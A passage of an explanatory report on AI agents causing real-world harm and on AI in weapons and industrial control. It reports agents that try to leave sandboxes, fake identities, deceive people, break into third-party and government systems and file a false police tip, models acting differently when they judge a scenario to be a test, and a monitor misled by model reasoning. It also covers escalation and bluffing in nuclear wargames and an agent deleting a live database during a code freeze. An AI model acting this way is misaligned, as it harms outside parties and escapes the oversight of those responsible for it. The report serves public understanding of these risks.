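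Anthropic also built simulated versions of these situations and tested its other models in them. In one, the model faced a capture-the-flag task that it could solve only by going outside the stated limits. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In another, the model had ordinary software work that it could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

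| Model | Severely harmful act in capture-the-flag task | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models across all these simulations. It was clearly the worst on the capture-the-flag task, but by Anthropic's own figures the older and weaker Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. The newest models do better in the sandbox simulations. On the capture-the-flag task, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do much better than Mythos 5 but no better than the Opus models of early 2026.

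The percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because another AI ran the simulations and was trying to draw out bad behavior. Also, every time a model did serious harm in the capture-the-flag simulation, its reasoning treated some part of the situation as fake, and the situation was fake. So the rates can't show what the same model would do if it were convinced that the people were real, and nobody has solved this problem.

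In October, AISI (2026) examined how alignment failures had contributed to its July incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe the technical work in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They rebuilt the original test as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers count bad behavior as evidence of misalignment even if the model concludes in its reasoning that the situation is only a test.

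Both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. This matters because improvements from better training should carry over to real work, while good behavior that depends on noticing a test would not.

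### A false police tip and a health portal

The agents in those tests were supposed to be hacking something. Two other cases began with harmless tasks.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old Anthropic model, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen live web pages and carry them out. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). One page was about the murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

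The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no detective acted on it. Anthropic told the police about the tip 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay unacceptable and said their cases "involve real victims, grieving families", as quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

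The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or a special key. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that Claude also submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before sending them. Anthropic considered all these cases much less serious than its earlier ones and called the real-world impact minimal.

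In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, on June 18. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) describes the agent's task as health research. Anyone could reach the portal's public side over the internet, but the agent got into the rest without a private account or password. It reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

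OpenAI discovered the activity in mid-August and informed the government on September 10, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) puts the total delay at 84 days. Government staff read the email the next day, took four more days to alert the national cybersecurity agency, and did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that messages released since then show further delays and worries in Canberra.

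### How the cases compare

| Case | Access | Instructions | Safeguards | Who found it, and when | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI tests | Open internet, on purpose | Break into a simulated network; nothing about leaving outsiders alone | Sandbox on, cyber filters off, no live monitoring | AISI, within three days | None found |
| Anthropic's cyber tests | Open internet, by mistake | Break into a fictional target; told there was no internet | Cyber filters off, no live monitoring | Anthropic, up to seven months later | Real systems entered, data taken, a user account deleted |
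| Philadelphia | Live web pages and forms | Invent and perform tasks; several bans, none on forms | Written rules; police spam check | Anthropic, which told police after 81 days | One false tip, not pursued |
| Medicare | Public side of the portal; no password | Health research | The portal's own restrictions, which failed | OpenAI, after about two months | Non-public files reached; no sign of patient records |

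The agents with the widest access did not do the most damage. AISI deliberately gave its agents open access, and they caused no known harm, while Anthropic's models were supposed to have no connection but got into several organizations' systems. The Medicare agent started with no more access than a member of the public. Limiting an agent to public websites is a weaker restriction than it sounds, because a capable agent may be able to use a public page to get into private systems.

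Detection was poor in all of these incidents. AISI noticed its incident while it was still happening, but through an alarm built for something else. Anthropic's cyber cases and the Medicare breach came to light only because OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted both companies to review old records. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents arose from different failures, but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them, and that "you just don't test without monitoring."

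How well monitoring works depends on what the monitor sees, though. When Anthropic ran its existing after-the-fact monitor on the PyPI transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor, itself an AI, to treat everything as simulated. When the monitor saw only the model's actions, it flagged about half of them.

The harm was small in every case, partly because of luck. The malicious software on PyPI reached companies that specialize in handling malicious software. A less careful maintainer might have accepted the code in the AISI case, and the false tip might have reached a detective.

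### Misaligned agents or badly designed tests?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of agents "going rogue" hides the decisions people made. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote more bluntly that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies".

In the AISI and Anthropic tests, people had told a model to break into systems, switched off its filters and left a connection open. Anthropic also told its models something false about where they were. Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times but couldn't. Clear instructions worked, at least for a while, when people gave them, and the Philadelphia model broke no written rule.

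But the tests alone don't explain the behavior, because different models behaved very differently in the same test. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulation, the rate of severe harm ranged from 12% for Sonnet 5 to 82% for Mythos 5. Mistaken belief doesn't explain everything either, since Mythos 5 went ahead about as often when it had reasoned that the target might be real. The Medicare agent wasn't taking a hacking test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, stressed that similar behavior has appeared at several companies with strong commercial reasons to prevent it. He told Scientific American that preventing it therefore seems to be hard.

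Poor test design mostly explains why the agents' actions reached real people, while the models' tendencies explain why some agents acted on the opportunity and others did not. Neither explanation requires an agent with aims of its own, and Anthropic found no sign of one in its cases, where each model was still trying to finish its assigned task. Most of the detailed evidence about those models comes from Anthropic, which often used other Claude models as graders. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate, with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff.

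The distinction is also less clear given where the tendencies came from. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic had early versions of some exercises that set an impossible task and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of the model with these exercises and another without them. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now believes that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

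## How do AI systems behave in decisions about weapons?

The agents in those incidents acted directly on other people's computers. In war, AI systems have mostly recommended what people should look at and what they should attack.

An AI system can play three parts in the use of a weapon. It can analyze information, for example by searching satellite photographs and labeling a building as a barracks. It can recommend an action by putting the barracks on a list of targets and proposing a missile. It can also release a weapon by launching the missile itself. Only release gives the system direct actuation, but a recommendation can have nearly the same effect, just as the water company's agent could open the valve by editing the maintenance schedule. If officers approve nearly everything on the list, the software that writes it largely determines what the missiles hit.

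Researchers can't test language models with real weapons, so they use simulations to study how the models make decisions about them. The 2026 war in Iran provides some evidence of how AI systems analyze information and make recommendations in real use.

### Nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known simulation and reported it in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers that loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

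On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action, and then chose its actual one. Both sides chose at the same time. Their options formed an escalation ladder, an idea from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, in which each rung is a more serious step than the one below. Payne's ladder has 30 rungs. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one is a return to the starting positions. The next 11 are diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps, and the top ten are nuclear, ending with an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

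In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached or passed the rung for a tactical nuclear strike, a limited strike on a military target. Payne counts by rung, and some higher rungs are threats, so the 95% may include a game in which no nuclear weapon went off. In the one remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond talk of nuclear weapons. In 76% of all games, at least one side went as far as threatening the other's cities. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

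No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest option any model chose was a return to the starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules of the game may provide a simpler explanation. The side that picks the higher rung generally gains ground in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a side that gains enough ground wins outright. The briefings also encourage escalation. One warns that allies will defect if the leader backs down, and another says that the side that strikes first will probably survive while the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation." A model that plays to win therefore has little reason to concede anything. The result has some relevance to real crises,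 because real leaders also feel pressure not to look weak, but the 95% figure describes how three models played a game that rewards escalation.

The models also bluffed. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had said it would, and its opponents failed to adjust. The game allowed and often rewarded bluffing, but this behavior is still a reason not to rely on a model's stated intentions when the stakes rise.

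GPT-5.2's behavior varied more with the setting than the other models' did. It reached a tactical strike or higher in one of six games without a deadline, and lost all four of those it played against other models. In the eight games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six. Payne notes that the deadline games also had different storylines, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Still, an AI adviser that seems cautious in a test without a deadline may not stay cautious in a crisis.

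GPT-5.2 also ended up in full strategic nuclear war twice, both times because of the simulation's accident rule, which gives each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of going one to three rungs further up the escalation ladder than the player intended. In one game, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, one rung below full strategic war. In the other, it had chosen a campaign of tactical strikes, three rungs below, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets." Payne mistakenly writes in a few footnotes that the model chose all-out war. Only Gemini chose full strategic war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing presented a first strike as the way to survive.

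The accident rule doesn't make GPT-5.2's play safe. A player near the top of the ladder has little room for error. If each nuclear-level move has a 10% chance of an accident, ten such moves have about a 65% chance of at least one. In Payne's tournament, 86% of games had an accident.

Two years earlier, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had found escalation in older models, as they summarized in Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight countries and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade deals to nuclear launches. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human feedback, the usual method for making a model follow instructions and avoid harm.

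### A benchmark with much lower figures

In August 2026, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that also builds decision software for the US military, published a different kind of test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) consists of single questions, each with a fixed set of answers. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers then varied which real country was making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

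The escalation questions had five possible answers: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

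The models were much less consistent than those averages suggest. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the answers in a different order, a model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Some variation is normal, because language models choose their words partly at random. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give the same answer in all five runs about 44% of the time. More worryingly, on 24% of prompts the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and an officer who asked only once would not see this inconsistency.

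A model can be consistent without being restrained. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

The answers also varied with the country making the decision. Averaged over all the models, 31% of answers were nuclear when that country was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, since countries differ in when they say they would use nuclear weapons, and models sometimes cited China's pledge not to use them first. Adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most about eight percentage points.

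### Why 95% and 2% can both be right

Payne counted games with at least one nuclear strike (95%), while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average, so a typical game involved about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include one. At 8%, the lowest benchmark rate for threats and strikes combined, about 92% of games would include at least one threat or strike. All of Payne's games included at least some nuclear signaling.

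Differences in counting therefore explain most of the gap for threats but only about half of it for actual use. Most of the rest probably comes from how the tests are designed. In Payne's games, each move builds on the last, so a model may face an opponent that has already escalated, a shrinking territory and a deadline. In the benchmark, each question stands alone and there is nothing to win. Its reviewers also checked the scenarios for wording that might push a model toward one answer. A real crisis would last much longer than one question, but a model would not earn points for choosing the more violent option.

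### Japanese, English and the same model in three tests

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that even the language a prompt is written in can change a model's decision. Touchent asked nine models to advise an invented country on the last move of a ten-round contest with a rival that had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. Launching a nuclear weapon guaranteed victory. The prompt called the contest an academic simulation and didn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each version 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

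When Alpha was winning easily and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When launching was the only way to avoid defeat, the language made little difference.

The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. In the easy-win scenario with an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when instructed to reason in English and 37% when instructed to reason in Japanese. Adding the instruction to reason in English had itself raised the rate from 40%, a change about as large as the difference between the two languages.

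In Japanese, the model often brought up moral cost or the loss of life, although the prompt mentioned neither. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings shaped what the models learned. This is plausible but unproven, and no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Translation isn't a dependable safeguard. In the easy-win scenario, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs, and every French and Portuguese run. Five other models launched in most runs in every language, which may simply have been correct play, since launching always won.

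GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, with very different results.

| Setting | What the figure counts | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Games in which it reached a tactical strike or higher | 1 of 6 |
| Payne, deadline | Games in which it reached a tactical strike or higher | 8 of 8 |
| Jensen and colleagues | Escalation answers that chose nuclear use | Under 2% |
| Touchent, English | Runs that ended in a launch | 100% |

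A defense ministry that saw only one of these rows could conclude that GPT-5.2 was very cautious or that it always launches, depending on which row it saw. The figures can't be combined into a general rate at which the model would use nuclear weapons, so a ministry would have to test it on a task close to the one it planned to give it.

### Do these games tell us anything about war?

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, who both work with wargames, think many people have misread such studies. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that treating games between language models as wargames is a "category error." Wargames are used to study how people judge and decide under pressure, and they are valuable largely because the players explain themselves. A game between models provides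 information about the models, but little about how a crisis between human leaders would go.

They also think escalation is to be expected, given the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and strategists have written much less about accepting defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data.

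The first argument is right about human crises, but it does little to answer the fear about AI and weapons, because assessing that fear requires information about models. The second offers a reason why models escalate, but no reason to think the same models would be more careful as advisers, since they would have been trained on the same text. Panda and Reddie accept that Payne's study is useful for understanding and improving the models.

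A bigger problem is that neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people for comparison, and people might also escalate in Payne's game under the same scoring. Jensen's team cites an earlier wargame between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that game had no nuclear options. The studies therefore don't establish that models are more warlike than people, though they do show that a model's advice can change with the deadline, the language, the country and chance, often without the user noticing.

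AI systems' behavior in these decisions matters mainly when they advise humans. As Payne wrote in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT," and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne is concerned about models that support human strategists, and about lower-level combat decisions.

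### Maven and the Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm in war, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Some other counts are higher.

US forces were relying on the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from Palantir. Maven brings intelligence from many sources into one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. It cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. In the terms used above,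 Maven both analyzed information and recommended actions.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was once inside the base's perimeter, but a wall separated the two by 2016, and the school had its own website, according to Air Force Times. The New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have been the reason. Officials confirmed the report to the Washington Post, whose story ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

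AP (2026) reported that four months after the strike, the US government had not formally accepted blame or released its findings. In October, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, whose accounts differ.

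Accounts of the Minab school strike differ most about AI's role. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with old intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter post openly hostile to the administration. Semafor's sources blamed people instead. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

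These accounts may differ less than they seem to. If a database still listed the building as part of a military base, a program could recommend it as a target without malfunctioning. Whether that counts as a failure of AI depends partly on whether one expects the program to notice that the record is old.

The role of Anthropic's Claude, which was built into Maven, is also unclear. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. According to The Decoder, earlier reports said Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account shows that Claude picked the school.

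According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base next door. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that they had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Aiming at the school is compatible with the outdated-data account, because forces can aim precisely at a building they wrongly believe to be military.

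### A human made the decision

Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans approved the strike, according to Particle News. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a human made the final decision, EconoTimes reports. If they are right, the strike met the condition that 79% of Americans had set in the Morning Consult poll three days earlier, that a human make the final decision whenever the military uses lethal force.

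Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too much. Particle News reports that researchers warn it can hide errors even when the software does its narrow task well. A reviewer who has seen a system be right hundreds of times reasonably expects it to be right again, so each check gets a little quicker. Rejecting a target also takes time and an explanation that approving one doesn't. The reviewer still makes the final decision, but may no longer exercise much independent judgment.

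Speed makes this worse. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If twenty teams shared the work around the clock, each would have just under half an hour per target. This is only a rough guide, because the number of teams is invented and militaries prepare many targets long before a war. But commanders have a reason to shorten the check, because software that cuts the planning of a strike from hours to minutes saves less time if people then spend hours checking the result.

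A human check also helps less when the person and the machine rely on the same information. Suppose a system wrongly labels one target in 100 as military, and reviewers with fresh photographs catch nine in ten of those mistakes. Among 1,000 targets, the system would make ten mistakes and the reviewers would miss one. If the reviewers see only the database that caused the mistakes, they may catch almost none. Semafor describes something like this at Minab. Public information showed a school on the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

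That would be a failure of information more than automation bias, since even a skeptical reviewer might have approved the strike. Investigators also found that staff had missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that military computer systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarized. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency," as The New Arab reported in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, officials trusted the software's target but ignored its warnings, which suggests haste more than deference to a machine.

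Bloomberg's report of too much reliance on AI comes closest to describing automation bias, but the public evidence isn't enough to say how much that bias contributed. Data on how long reviewers spent on each target and how often they rejected one would help, though a very low rejection rate could mean either that the recommendations were good or that nobody was really checking them. A military could test how well reviewers check by adding known mistakes to the list during exercises and counting how many they catch.

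## What happens when software runs power, water or markets?

Software adjusts a power station's valves all day, sometimes many times a second, so nobody can approve every movement, whereas an officer can, at least in principle, spend half an hour checking a target. Engineers therefore had to find other ways to keep that software from doing harm, and they began decades before anyone could connect a language model to it.

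### From sensor to valve

An industrial control system consists mostly of control loops. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the parts in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures something physical, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called a set point, works out a correction, and sends a command to an actuator, a device such as a valve, motor or circuit breaker. The actuator changes the process, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop starts again. Each pass takes from milliseconds to minutes. Operators watch on a screen and can change the set point.

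Suppose a water company wants to keep four meters of water in a tank. A controller opens the inlet valve when the level drops to 3.8 meters and closes it at four. An AI could be added to this system in three ways. It could suggest a target, such as 4.5 meters before a hot afternoon, and an operator would decide whether to enter it. It could enter the target itself, but the controller would accept only targets between three and five meters. Or it could replace the controller and move the valve itself.

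A fixed range blocks absurd targets but not every harmful pattern. An AI that switched the target between three and five meters every minute would wear out the pumps without leaving the range. The company would also have to limit how quickly the target can change.

### A shutdown the controller can't prevent

Controllers fail with or without an AI setting their targets, so chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants usually have a separate safety system with its own sensors, logic and valves. It serves only to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Suppose the pressure gauge on a chemical tank sticks at 6 bar. The controller keeps pumping, because 6 bar is normal. The safety system's own gauge reads 10 bar, so it cuts off the pump. If the safety system has no connection to the controller, an AI that runs the controller can't change the threshold or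 switch the pump back on.

Accidents are much rarer when the controller and the safety system fail independently. In an invented example, the controller fails dangerously once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. But if one controller failure in ten also disables the safety system, accidents happen about once in 92 years. This is why engineers traditionally kept the two systems physically separate. NIST notes that some newer designs connect them so that the safety system can pass information to the controller. The connection may also let a fault or an intruder spread from one system to the other.

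A safety system is also limited to dangers that somebody identified in advance, and it needs a safe state to go to. A chemical reactor can usually shut down safely, but a power station that disconnects itself to protect its equipment leaves the grid short of electricity. NIST describes how the loss of one communications network could take a large generator offline, unbalance the grid and black out a wide area, including its water treatment plants.

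### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. It had direct access to the stock market and nothing like an independent safety system. Its failure on August 1 of that year involved an ordinary program, not AI, but the program had a great deal of power to act on the market. The fullest account is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator.

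Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the old code. When trading opened, a setting in the new orders activated the old function. Without the counter to stop it, the server kept sending smaller orders after the customers' orders were complete.

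The router turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second, while staff looked for the cause. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion in unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion in shares it didn't own. The company first put its loss at about $440 million. The SEC later put it at more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it didn't show the limits and couldn't stop an order. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

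An automatic stop would have helped far more than a quicker employee. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could block orders. The account's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit would have acted within about a second. The stop might also have occasionally interrupted normal trading, because the account held other positions.

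The losses took Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its parent company merged with a rival, GETCO, in July 2013. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, and Knight agreed to pay for an independent review of its controls. The fine was the first under a rule requiring brokers to limit the risks of their market access, according to the SEC (2013). The rule was already in force in 2012, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the company met it. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

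The SEC wrote that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The same risk applies to AI agents, though a capable agent might have noticed that Knight Capital's orders had already been filled. The Knight case is better evidence of the danger of missing limits than of how often an AI would make such a mistake.

### Cooling Google's data centers

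Google gave an AI considerable control over machinery but added checks. In 2016, its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that advised the operators of Google's data centers on how to cool their servers with less electricity. The operators found the advice too much work to carry out and asked whether the system could do it by itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that could carry out its own advice.

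Every five minutes, the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different settings would affect energy use. It discards any setting whose predicted effect is too uncertain or that would break the operators' safety limits, and sends the best of the rest to the data center. The local control system there checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. If the AI breaks a limit, the equipment automatically goes to a neutral state. Operators can also take over at any time, and the ordinary rule-based controls then resume. Gamble and Gao call this direct control because no person carries out the instructions, but the second check makes it closer to setting targets within fixed bounds.

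The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Google gave up some possible savings by keeping the AI within a narrow operating range, which it planned to widen as the technology matured. The safety record comes from the developers, who had run the system for only months.

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues adapted the method to a university campus and to a building with shops, apartments and a clinic. The AI and the ordinary controller mostly alternated days for three months at each site. The AI used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the other building. These savings are smaller than Google's 30%, but the comparison is stricter because the researchers tuned the ordinary controller first and compared the two in similar weather.

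The experiment shows how hard it is to write good limits. The software could guarantee that the AI obeyed 59 limits on its commands, but it could only predict whether the AI would stay within 24 limits on the resulting conditions, such as water temperatures. The AI crossed some of the limits on conditions, about as often as the building's ordinary controller did. Building managers could easily recognize a bad situation but found it very hard to list every one in advance. Sometimes their limits conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action. When no action was safe, the system handed control back to the ordinary controller, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

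Cooling is a relatively low-risk system to put under AI control. Temperatures change slowly enough for a five-minute cycle, and going back to the ordinary controls mainly uses more electricity. An AI balancing a power grid would have much less time to act, and its operators might have no equally good fallback.

Jim Gao later co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control of data-center cooling. In March 2026, it announced a method for liquid-cooled AI data centers, developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the computing company CoreWeave. Phaidra claims on its product page, *Liquid Cooling Agent*, that the system cuts temperature spikes from 5–6°C to about 1°C and responds in seconds instead of minutes. The faster response also leaves less time for a person to step in.

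### How far AI controls such systems in 2026

The most useful official description is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical systems, published the guidance on December 3, 2025 with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain.

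CISA and its partners sort AI by how close it is to the equipment. Operators typically use predictive models near the machinery, where the models use past readings to spot a failing pump or forecast when a generator needs maintenance. Some modern controllers also run small models to balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Language models typically run further away, on office networks, where they analyze exported data and help plan work.

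In power and water, AI seems to be used mostly for monitoring and advice, while the best-documented cases of AI control are in cooling. This picture is rough because CISA and its partners list potential uses alongside established ones and don't count how many utilities have adopted them. They also report that manufacturers increasingly build AI into control equipment, which sometimes needs an internet connection. A utility could therefore end up with AI in its control equipment by replacing an old device.

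Language models used only for office work can still indirectly affect physical equipment. CISA and its partners list optimizing maintenance schedules as one use for them, and those schedules can affect equipment such as a water company's valve.

CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI but gives it no permanent connection back into the plant's systems. They also want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control, and staff to keep practicing the necessary manual skills.

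This is good advice, and much of it matches what Google did in 2018. But it is voluntary and describes what the agencies want, so it is little evidence of what utilities do.

### When agents damaged live systems

Most of the documented damage by AI agents in ordinary work has been to data. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing what they want. The agent deleted the app's live database of business contacts. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, according to The Stack.

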